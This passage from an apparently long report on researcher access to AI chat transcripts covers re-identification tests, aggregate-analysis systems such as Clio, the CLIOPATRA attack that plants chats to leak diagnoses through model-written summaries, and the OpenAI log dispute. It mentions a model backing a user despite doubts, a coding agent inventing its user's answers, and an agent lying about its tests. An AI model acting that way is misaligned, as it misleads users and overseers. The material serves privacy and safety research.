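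The company should also check whether any of the descriptions leads to a name. It should count wrong names as a separate harm. In Wen and Li's tests, the right name sometimes appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer. In 82% of those cases, it named a specific person who had nothing to do with the transcript.

### Why a failed attack proves little

If testers identify nobody, they have shown only that one method failed on one date. When they identify none of 3,000 people, the same attack would probably identify fewer than 0.1% of the rest, but a better attack might identify many more.

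An attack can improve a lot during development. Morris and colleagues' first attempt to match clinical notes to patients was right 5% of the time. They then chose notes that contained more of the details in the patient's record and gave the model four times as much of each note. Accuracy rose to 90%, measured on the notes used in training. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the notes would have looked fairly safe.

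The same agent can give different answers on different days. When Wen and Li reran the agent on the 60 Anthropic interviews for which it had found only the dataset itself, 11 led to an individual. The company should run each attack several times and count a person as identified if any run finds the right name.

### Retesting

Models are quickly getting better at identifying people from transcripts. On the 143 transcripts that Wen and Li used to test defences, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, used search to identify 42% of people. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the trend, because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new.

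New public information can also make people easier to identify. The pharmacist's transcript might pass in March and fail in June because the hospital's newsletter has since published a staff profile that mentions the twins. A data breach or another company's release of chats could provide the information needed to identify someone.

The company should therefore set a date for the next test, perhaps in six months, and test earlier if a much stronger model appears, a relevant dataset becomes public or a researcher reports a leak. Ford and colleagues note that approved researchers who use medical text usually have to report any identifiers they find. Using the same planted transcripts each time shows how much attackers have improved, and adding new ones prevents the company from tuning its defences to a familiar set.

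Retesting helps only if the company can act on the result. It can withdraw access to transcripts on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Before a public release, it should therefore give its simulated attackers help that real ones may not need in a few years. For example, Wen and Li found that agents usually succeeded once a page naming the person appeared in their search results, so testers could give an agent that page along with several others and see whether it matches the right one to the transcript. If it does, the person could be identified once search improves.

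### Releasing, altering, restricting or withholding

Ford and colleagues suggest thinking of the risk from missed identifiers as a product:

risk = chance of a leak × chance that an attacker recognises it × chance that the attacker gets access

They put the formula's second and third terms close to zero for medical notes that contain surrogates and stay in a secure research environment. Their estimate for the second may be too low, since readers found 27% of the leaks in Carrell and colleagues' 2020 test. For a public release, the third is effectively one. The formula also omits the risk that an attacker identifies people from their jobs, families and life events, which Ford and colleagues say nobody can quantify for free text.

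The decision therefore needs judgement as well as numbers.

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Release publicly | The leak bound is below the limit, reviewers find no severe leaks, and attackers name nobody even with extra help |
| Alter and retest | The failures have a cause that the company can fix without removing what researchers need |
| Restrict to approved researchers | Strangers fail but acquaintances or stronger attackers may succeed, and the company can control and withdraw access |
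| Withhold | Attackers can name people from details that the study needs, and access controls wouldn't reduce the likely harm enough |

The company can handle some of the 100,000 transcripts differently from others. For example, it could publish simple requests for recipes and restrict access to the transcript about the pharmacist's dispute with Farrow. But removing the transcripts that fail the test can bias the research, because the most identifying conversations may also be the ones in which users were most vulnerable. The company should report how many transcripts it removed and what kinds of conversation they contained.

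The record of the decision should let a critic repeat the reasoning. It should include the limits set in advance, how the company drew each sample, the number of identifiers behind each recall figure, the share of planted leaks that reviewers caught, and the models, dates and budgets used in the attacks. It should also list the failed tests that came before the final one, because a company that tries ten versions of its pipeline and publishes only the clean result may have drawn a lucky sample.

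## Giving researchers aggregate results instead of transcripts

A company can answer researchers' questions about its transcripts without sharing them. A model analyzes the conversations on the company's servers, and the company releases only counts and descriptions of groups. This protects Denise Farrow much better than redaction does because no outsider reads the message that names her, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the model interpreted that message correctly.

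### How Anthropic Insights works

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic Insights, originally called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Anthropic draws a sample of conversations.
2. A model reads each one and answers a fixed list of questions. Some answers are free text ("What task is the user working on?"), and others are numbers or choices from a list. The prompt tells the model to leave out private details.
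3. Software converts the free-text answers into embeddings and sorts similar ones into groups. It simply tallies the other answers.
4. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
6. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

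In step 2, the pharmacist's conversation might become "The user wants advice on reporting a colleague for forging a record". The software would group it with similar requests, and researchers might see only the title "Advise on reporting workplace misconduct" and the number of conversations. They could also see other statistics about the group, such as the share of replies that agreed with the user.

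The method cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, and it identifies topics well. Human reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and about 3% of the conversations in a typical group didn't clearly belong there. In tests on invented conversations, the method identified the correct broad topic for 94% of ordinary conversations and 84% of concerning ones. But Anthropic warns that these tests didn't cover questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, which are the questions safety researchers are most likely to ask.

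### The 2026 pilot

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. A Stanford lab studied how people work with AI and an Oxford lab studied how people feel while using it, both using conversations from the Claude.ai chatbot. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied the coding agent Claude Code, using only sessions from people who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

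The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions, and its staff ran the system and read every group description before sharing the results. The contracts limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy, so the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

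| Study | Groups redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question because Anthropic removed all its results, suspecting the wording had produced misleading groups. Anthropic shared most of the groups that described misuse, but held back details of how users had got around its safeguards. Withholding these details is reasonable for data it planned to publish, but it removes evidence researchers would need to study how safeguards fail.

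The researchers could choose their own questions and draw their own conclusions, but they depended on Anthropic for everything else. Anthropic chose partners it already knew, paid for the runs, operated the system and had the final say over which results to share. Claude also read the conversations, so the counts could miss any fault that Claude fails to recognise in its own replies. Anthropic published the results the partners received, so other people can reanalyse the counts but cannot repeat Claude's reading of the conversations.

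### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic also gave the results and its threat model to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users, with $1,000 in Claude credits and more available. They did not identify anyone and found no violation of the threat model.

The auditors did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the description contained phrases distinctive to that software. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy harm, since the project has many unrelated users and the link exposed none of them. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording, and test future releases with the auditors' linking method.

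Readers can sometimes work out a count that the system has hidden. If a group of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic doesn't treat this as a harm unless it leads to one of the four harms in its threat model.

The audit is good evidence that a stranger would struggle to identify anyone from these particular results. It didn't test an attacker who tampers with the conversations that go into the system.

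### Attacks that plant conversations

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that kind of attack in *CLIOPATRA*, using their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical chats into WildChat conversations. Their simulated attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the diagnosis. The attacker planted chats designed to be grouped with the target's chat and to trick the models into revealing the diagnosis in the group's description.

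With 1,000 WildChat conversations and Claude models running the system, the attacker got the diagnosis right for 39% of targets, compared with 22% when guessing from the known facts alone. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description seemed to reveal the diagnosis, answered for 17% of targets and was right every time. With Qwen, a family of open models, running the system instead, the cautious attacker answered for 65% of targets and was right 98% of the time.

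The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. When the cautious attacker knew five symptoms, it recovered the diagnosis for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000, again with Claude models.

Several of Clio's protections did little to stop the attack. A minimum group size doesn't help much if the attacker supplies the other members of the group. The model that checks descriptions passed all 163 that revealed a diagnosis to the attacker, and gave more than half of them the top privacy score. Human reviewers might have noticed these descriptions, so the team also tested a version of the attack that disguised the leak as a harmless topic. This version worked almost as often with Claude models.

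When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In a threat model published later, Anthropic says planting conversations is possible but "extremely difficult in practice", because an attacker wouldn't know the study's questions or dates in advance and most planted chats wouldn't be sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design early, and that the Imperial audit didn't consider this.

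Random sampling is probably the best defence. If a study samples one chat in 1,000, an attacker who needs 49 planted chats in the sample has to submit about 49,000. The target's chat still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, which the attacker can't improve. Sampling is a weaker defence in studies of rare behaviour, which may have to include most of the chats on a narrow subject to find enough cases.

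### Google's formal guarantee

Google's framework uses differential privacy to limit how much any one conversation can affect the results, rather than relying on a model to leave out private details (Knop and Liu, 2025, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*).

The software groups similar conversations using a method that adds random noise. A model then picks up to five keywords for each conversation. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords in each group. A model writes a description of the group from those keywords alone. Whatever other chats an attacker plants, the target's chat can affect the description only through the noisy grouping and keyword counts.

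The main drawback is lost detail. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares the framework with a simplified version of Clio on a public set of chats. With the loosest privacy setting, the framework covered 72% of the topics the simplified Clio found. With the strictest, it covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting wasn't very strict. Its privacy budgets add up to ε = 5, which in the worst case would let an attacker go from 50% to 99% certainty that a particular conversation was in the data.

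Google's framework did withstand the planting attack better than Clio. When Annamalai and colleagues ran the cautious attack with Claude models, its answers were right 100% of the time against Clio, 65% against Google's framework at ε = 50, and 48% at ε = 25. Privacy budgets this large offer almost no formal protection, so the improvement came from the noise itself. One of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz, also helped develop Google's framework.

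Google has since used the framework with a far stricter privacy budget. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. They released about 800 groups with a total ε of at most 0.04, which would raise an attacker's certainty from 50% to at most 51%. The large sample probably helped, because the same amount of noise distorts large counts less than small ones. The noise still ruled out precise comparisons of features such as prompt length.

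The privacy limit applies per conversation, so for someone with 100 conversations in the data, it weakens to ε = 4 and the attacker's certainty could reach 98%. Google's framework is one of several options with a formal guarantee, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five.

### Measuring how common a behaviour is

Aggregate results are most useful to safety researchers who already know what they are looking for. *Who's in Charge?* used Clio on 1.5 million conversations and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. People couldn't read that many conversations, and a much smaller sample would contain very few severe cases.

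When a behaviour is this rare, even a small error rate can swamp the result. Suppose a share p of conversations really contain it, the model catches a share s of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest. Then

reported rate = ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose 0.1% of conversations contain the behavior being counted, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. The reported rate is then about 1.1%, or 11 times the true rate. Researchers can correct for this if they know the classifier's error rates, but somebody has to read a sample of the conversations to measure them. The company could do this and publish the error rates with the results, although outsiders would then have to trust the company's reading.

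The wording of a question can also inflate the results. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the system will find something even when Claude did nothing wrong. Anthropic advises them to include an answer such as "nothing notable". It also recommends fixed categories for estimating how common something is, because the boundaries of open-ended groups can change each time the system runs.

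Group descriptions can make the problem worse by overstating harm, because the prompts that produce them encourage the model to name harms clearly. Anthropic warns that a group in which Claude merely agreed with users may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". That label would fit the pharmacist's conversation, in which the model backed the user despite its doubts. A researcher who sees only the label can't tell how many of the group's conversations are like that one and how many contain justified agreement.

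### Checking the model's reading

The Stanford study *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how little outsiders can do to check the model's answers. For each of their questions, the team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. At first, the labels matched 56% of the time. The team rewrote the prompts until the labels matched every time, but tested them on the same ten conversations that had guided the rewriting. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

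WildChat is also an imperfect test because it contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does. Anthropic found that some questions worked well on WildChat but sorted Claude conversations into misleading categories. Its own researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but outside partners couldn't, because every new set of results needed another privacy review. Anthropic says these errors are "hard to catch" because nobody can read the underlying conversations. That may be why Anthropic could only suspect that the Oxford question had gone wrong.

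Researchers can sometimes check results against outside evidence. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR had Claude estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, then compared estimates of this kind with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show that the estimates are right on average. The check used only 34 known times, and the analysis covered only seven METR staff. Unlike researchers given only aggregate results, METR had the transcripts and could look for the reason behind a strange estimate. Sycophancy and deception are harder to check against outside evidence, because there is usually no record of whether a reply was sycophantic or deceptive.

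### Failures nobody asked about

Anthropic designed Clio partly to find problems that nobody had anticipated, and it has done so inside the company. Tamkin and colleagues describe how it revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. But Anthropic's safety team, unlike outside researchers, uses a version with no minimum group size, can link the results to accounts, and has authorised staff who can read suspicious conversations.

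Researchers who see only aggregate results can detect a failure only if it is common enough to form a group. If a group needs at least 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000, they won't see anything rarer than one in 5,000. Raising the minimum to 500 for extra privacy would hide anything rarer than one in 500, including the severe cases of distorted beliefs, which would number at most 250 in a sample of that size. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour never occurs.

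A common failure can also be missing from the results if none of the questions covers it. In the session Transluce found, for example, a coding agent invented its user's answers. If the model is asked only what task the user wanted done, it will describe the code and leave out the invented answers before any grouping begins. To find that failure, a researcher would have to think of it in advance, or notice something odd in the results and ask for another run.

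### Quoting the evidence

Shao and colleagues say that working with grouped data kept them from doing detailed qualitative analysis or studying how individual conversations unfold. Their examples come from WildChat, so they illustrate the categories but don't show what happened in the Claude conversations the study counted.

Aggregate results make claims about a model's motives much harder to support. The best evidence that the model told the pharmacist something it doubted is a line in its reasoning: "They're upset, so I'll back them." An aggregate study would only count that line toward a percentage, so if the company argued that the model was just being supportive, the researcher couldn't quote the line in response.

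## Giving researchers controlled access to the text

A researcher has to read the line "They're upset, so I'll back them" to quote it, but the company can allow this without publishing the pharmacist's transcript. It can control who reads the text, where they read it and what they take with them.

### Matching access to the question

The company can start from the question a researcher wants to answer and work back to the least revealing material that would answer it.

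| Question | What researchers see | Who checks what gets out | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model treat invented users in tests? | Complete transcripts, released openly | The company, which looks for passwords, access keys and real people's details before release | Details from real material that testers started from |
| How common is a known behaviour? | Counts and descriptions of groups | The company's privacy reviewers | Sorting errors that outsiders can't see |
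| Does the behaviour depend on exact wording? | Scrubbed text, under contract | The researchers, following rules in the contract | An acquaintance, a careless recipient or a thief identifies someone |
| What caused this incident, or what has nobody thought to look for? | Full text, in a secure research environment or at the company's offices | A trained checker who works for neither side | Readers learn real people's secrets, and the company may control the room |

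The pharmacist's transcript could come under any of the last three rows, depending on the study. Researchers measuring how often the model supports accusations only need a count that includes it. Those studying how the model hides its doubts can use scrubbed text, and those judging whether reporting Farrow was good advice need the original.

Incident investigators may need the unaltered transcript. If a coding agent wiped a customer's database, the cause could be a file name, an error message or an instruction from an hour earlier, and a de-identification pipeline that replaced any of these could remove the explanation. People searching for unknown failures have a similar problem, because they can't say in advance which details to keep.

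Reading a small sample of transcripts can also make aggregate results much more trustworthy. The classifier that gave a rate of 1.1% when the true rate was 0.1% would flag about 2,700 of 250,000 conversations, and only 225 of those would be real cases. An outside researcher who reads 200 randomly chosen flagged conversations would find about 17 real cases. The researcher can then estimate that 8% of the flags are correct and report a rate near 0.09% instead of 1.1%.

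The 25 cases the classifier missed are scattered among about 247,000 unflagged conversations, so the researcher would have to read about 10,000 of those conversations to expect to find one.

### Who reads, where, and what leaves

British government statisticians developed a checklist called the Five Safes for sharing confidential data. It divides an access arrangement into five parts:

- Safe projects: is the study lawful, and worth the risk?
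- Safe people: do the researchers know the rules, and will they follow them?
- Safe settings: does the place where they work prevent copying and misuse?
- Safe data: how much identifying detail is left?
- Safe outputs: could the published results identify anyone?

A strong safeguard can make up for a weak one, so text that is too identifying for public download may be acceptable on a locked-down system with trained readers.

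MIMIC, the collection of Boston hospital records that supplied the discharge summaries in Burkin's tests, relies mainly on safe people and safe data. Before downloading the redacted notes, users must prove their identity, take a course on research with human subjects, and sign an agreement not to identify patients or pass the data on. Burkin, who works independently of any university, got access this way, and other approved users can rebuild the same test set from the same notes to check the results. Few arrangements for AI transcripts let outsiders get the data and check each other's results in this way.

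A hospital that lets researchers download notes relies on every one of them to be careful, because nobody sees what they do with files on their own computers. Data-use agreements often forbid sending notes to an outside AI service, but a researcher could easily paste a note into a chatbot. As precautions, Burkin ran every model that read the notes on one workstation and gave only counts and rates to a separate AI assistant that helped write the code. Burkin later searched the assistant's session logs and found no text from the notes.

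In a secure research environment, researchers log in to read and analyse transcripts but can't copy them, print them or reach the internet, so protection depends less on each researcher's care. For AI transcripts, the environment also needs a language model to help read them, ideally not the company's own, which may overlook its own faults. An open model can run inside the environment. The one in Burkin's study needed a single graphics card, but judging whether an agent lied probably takes a stronger model than finding names does.

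These environments can be frustrating to work in. In a copyright lawsuit, OpenAI let news publishers search its training data on laptops in one room in San Francisco. The News Plaintiffs (2026), who include *The New York Times* and the *Daily News*, say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, and that its engineers later erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the publishers had asked for the change that caused the loss, had stored their searches on a temporary drive by mistake, and only needed to run them again. Safety researchers could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on software, backups and working hours before they start.

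Before results leave the environment, somebody checks whether they could identify anyone. With transcripts, the usual risk is a quotation rather than a very small count, as it is in tables. A paper could quote the AI's line "They're upset, so I'll back them" without changes because it identifies nobody, but it couldn't do the same with the user's message. The checker needs the original text to tell which quotations are safe. The contract should also list the grounds for refusing an output, as Anthropic's did in its pilot.

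The system should log every search and every transcript that a researcher opens. Someone studying sycophancy has no reason to search for "Eastmere", and the log would reveal such a search. The log would also show the company which failures the researcher was investigating, so an independent operator should hold it during the study.

The ban on re-identification needs to carry penalties. A researcher who breaks it might owe damages and lose access, both for themselves and for their institution. In the UK, they might also face prosecution, because knowingly or recklessly re-identifying people in de-identified data is a crime unless the organisation responsible for the data consents or an exception applies. Researchers who come across a missed name should be able to report it without fear of punishment, or they will probably say nothing.

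### Conversations that users donate

Researchers can bypass the company by asking users for their chats, since many chatbots let people download their own history. The delusional spirals study and Zaman and Garimella's study of users in four countries both relied on donated histories, and the coding sessions in SWE-chat came from volunteers. The user consents, the researcher gets long linked histories, and the company can't choose what the researcher sees. But people mentioned in the chats, like Denise Farrow, haven't consented, so the researcher still has to protect them.

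The other problem is selection bias. Suppose that 1% of users have become dependent on a chatbot. If 5% of them donate their chats, perhaps because they want to warn others, while only 0.5% of everyone else does, the share of donors who are dependent is

(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 9%

That is nine times the true rate. If dependent users are ashamed instead, and only 0.05% of them donate, the share falls to about 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Researchers can't tell from the donated chats which has happened. Donors may also delete their most embarrassing conversations before donating.

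The company could help by inviting a random sample of users to donate, then publishing how those who agreed differ from those who didn't, for example in how much they use the chatbot. This would reveal only the differences the company can measure. Donated chats are therefore much better evidence of how a failure unfolds than of how common it is.

### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

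The best-documented example of a company handing over chat logs resulted from a court order. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to build AI products. A federal court in New York now handles that case together with similar lawsuits by other publishers and authors.

The publishers wanted chat logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. They later reduced this to 120 million, then accepted 20 million conversations dating from December 2022 to November 2024. They chose the conversations themselves from a list that gave details such as dates but no text.

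OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample of 20 million chats. It proposed to the court that it search the chats for agreed terms and for strings of words that also appear in the publishers' work, hand over the matches, and use classifiers to describe the rest (OpenAI, 2025). The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were related to their work, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats in the sample.

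Magistrate Judge Ona Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce all 20 million logs, with identifying details removed. She considered even the unrelated chats relevant because they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she relied on three safeguards for users: the logs had been reduced from tens of billions to 20 million, they would be de-identified, and a protective order limited what the parties could do with them.

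OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein with four main arguments:

- Scrubbing removes names, contact details and numbers, but leaves private facts about people's finances, health or immigration status.
- The users had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object.
- A protective order limits later use, but the publishers' side still reads the chats.
- The court had let the *Times* withhold its own staff's chat logs, which contained the same kind of private material.

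A *Times* spokesperson said OpenAI was misleading its users and denied that anyone's privacy was at risk, in a statement quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*.

Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also noted that OpenAI had found no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

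The spokesperson's denial is overstated, because agents have identified people from scrubbed interviews and chats, and a few of the 20 million users probably wrote enough about themselves for a determined reader to identify them. The judges' position is easier to defend because they didn't rely on scrubbing alone. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says that only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would see the chats. OpenAI later said that its access controls were designed to stop the *Times* copying or printing material that wasn't directly relevant. But the existence of these safeguards doesn't establish how many users those readers could identify if they tried.

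The de-identification led to a second dispute. An OpenAI engineer had estimated that one engineer, working on it a fifth of the time, could de-identify 20 million conversations in three to four weeks. The version OpenAI produced in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 1,000 per conversation. The News Plaintiffs quote Wang as calling the data "unusable" and OpenAI as calling the redactions "intentionally robust". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still hid many of their own names and web addresses, which they needed to search for.

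In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say that OpenAI had de-identified 78 million conversations by June 2023, long before it told the court how laborious de-identification would be. OpenAI said in May 2026 that the publishers had been able to inspect this dataset for over a year.

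In July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of withholding and destroying evidence. They allege that it deleted billions of chats and replaced more than 1.7 million conversations they had picked for the sample, some because it had deleted them and others because of a processing error. They say the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up live web pages. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

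Both sides care about the sample because OpenAI cites it as evidence. In an October 2026 brief, OpenAI said that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the publishers are right about the replacements, the count of 24 may be too low. As of mid-November, Stein had not decided whether the training was fair use, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

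Safety researchers can't demand evidence the way a party to a lawsuit can. But the case suggests that scrubbing millions of chats is practical, and that disputes are likely to be over which chats the company has kept, which it swaps, and what its software hides.

### Legal routes to access

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, designed mainly for social media, requires very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers non-public data for studying systemic risks, such as harm to children or to elections. A national regulator decides who qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. Burkin could get access to MIMIC without a university, but probably couldn't use this route.

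The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025 and allow for secure environments. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it has to propose another way to provide the data. The main limit for AI research is that the duty applies only to services the European Commission has designated, which need at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An AI company has to share chat logs under Article 40 only if the Commission has designated its chatbot or a service that contains it.

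The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. They also agree to give outside evaluators access to the models and, where available, their reasoning. These evaluators mostly produce transcripts with invented users (the first row of the table), so the code does little for researchers who want to know what happened to real users.

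*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the bills that the US Congress is considering. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

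The draft Great American AI Act would also use independent auditors. According to LawAI, it would have CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, supervise them, and would authorise $100 million a year for the centre. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has already given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

All of these plans focus on testing models. An evaluator inside a company could see test transcripts, including reasoning that the company doesn't publish, but would need separate authority to read customers' chats.

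### Objections to outside access

The most serious objection is that people will stop trusting chatbots. OpenAI argued in the *Times* case that people use ChatGPT for some of the most personal parts of their lives. If they think a stranger might read their chats, they may hide the crises that safety researchers hope to study. Explaining that the access is for safety may not reassure them, since the purpose of sharing made no detectable difference in Tran and colleagues' survey. Consent and anonymity did, so a company should ask users for consent where it can and limit how many transcripts people read.

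Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who replies that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. This is a fair point about OpenAI's motives, but it doesn't help auditors, who can only study what a company has kept. In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. A permanent audit programme could avoid interfering with deletion by sampling only from chats the company is keeping anyway, and deleting the sample afterwards.

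OpenAI also plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that nobody else, including OpenAI, can read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and a small team would see only the most serious cases. This would protect the pharmacist and Farrow better than any redaction software, but it would leave outside researchers with no text to audit unless users donated it.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. Transcripts can reveal hidden instructions to the model, how its safeguards work and, in agent logs, customers' source code. A competitor could learn from a large set of reasoning traces how to train a similar model. These are good reasons to keep such text in a secure environment and check what leaves it, but weaker reasons to refuse access altogether, because a researcher can report that an agent lied about its tests without publishing the code it was testing. Someone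 other than the company should settle disputes about what counts as secret, as the regulator does under Article 40.

Researchers' main complaint is that companies control too much of the process. Anthropic, for example, chose the partners for its pilot. It also found the programme slow and resource intensive, so it may not be able to offer access to many more partners. In September 2026, the advocacy group ARI, Consumer Reports and dozens of other organisations wrote to the US Senate that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026). They want mandatory, independent audits.

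An auditor that the company picks and pays isn't independent, even if the law requires the audit. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning the auditors and paying them from a fund that all the companies contribute to. It could also let the auditor draw the sample of transcripts, as the publishers did in the ChatGPT case, and require the company to explain every transcript it can't supply.

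Government could also do the work itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private auditing industry that would have to be built first. It also warns that a requirement to assess every new model is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up.

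That is a reasonable case for government evaluators when the tests use invented users. Real users' chats are different, because people may confide things about their immigration status, taxes or crimes that they would hide from officials most of all. The pharmacist might accept a university researcher reading about the stock count, but not a government inspector who could investigate the pharmacy.
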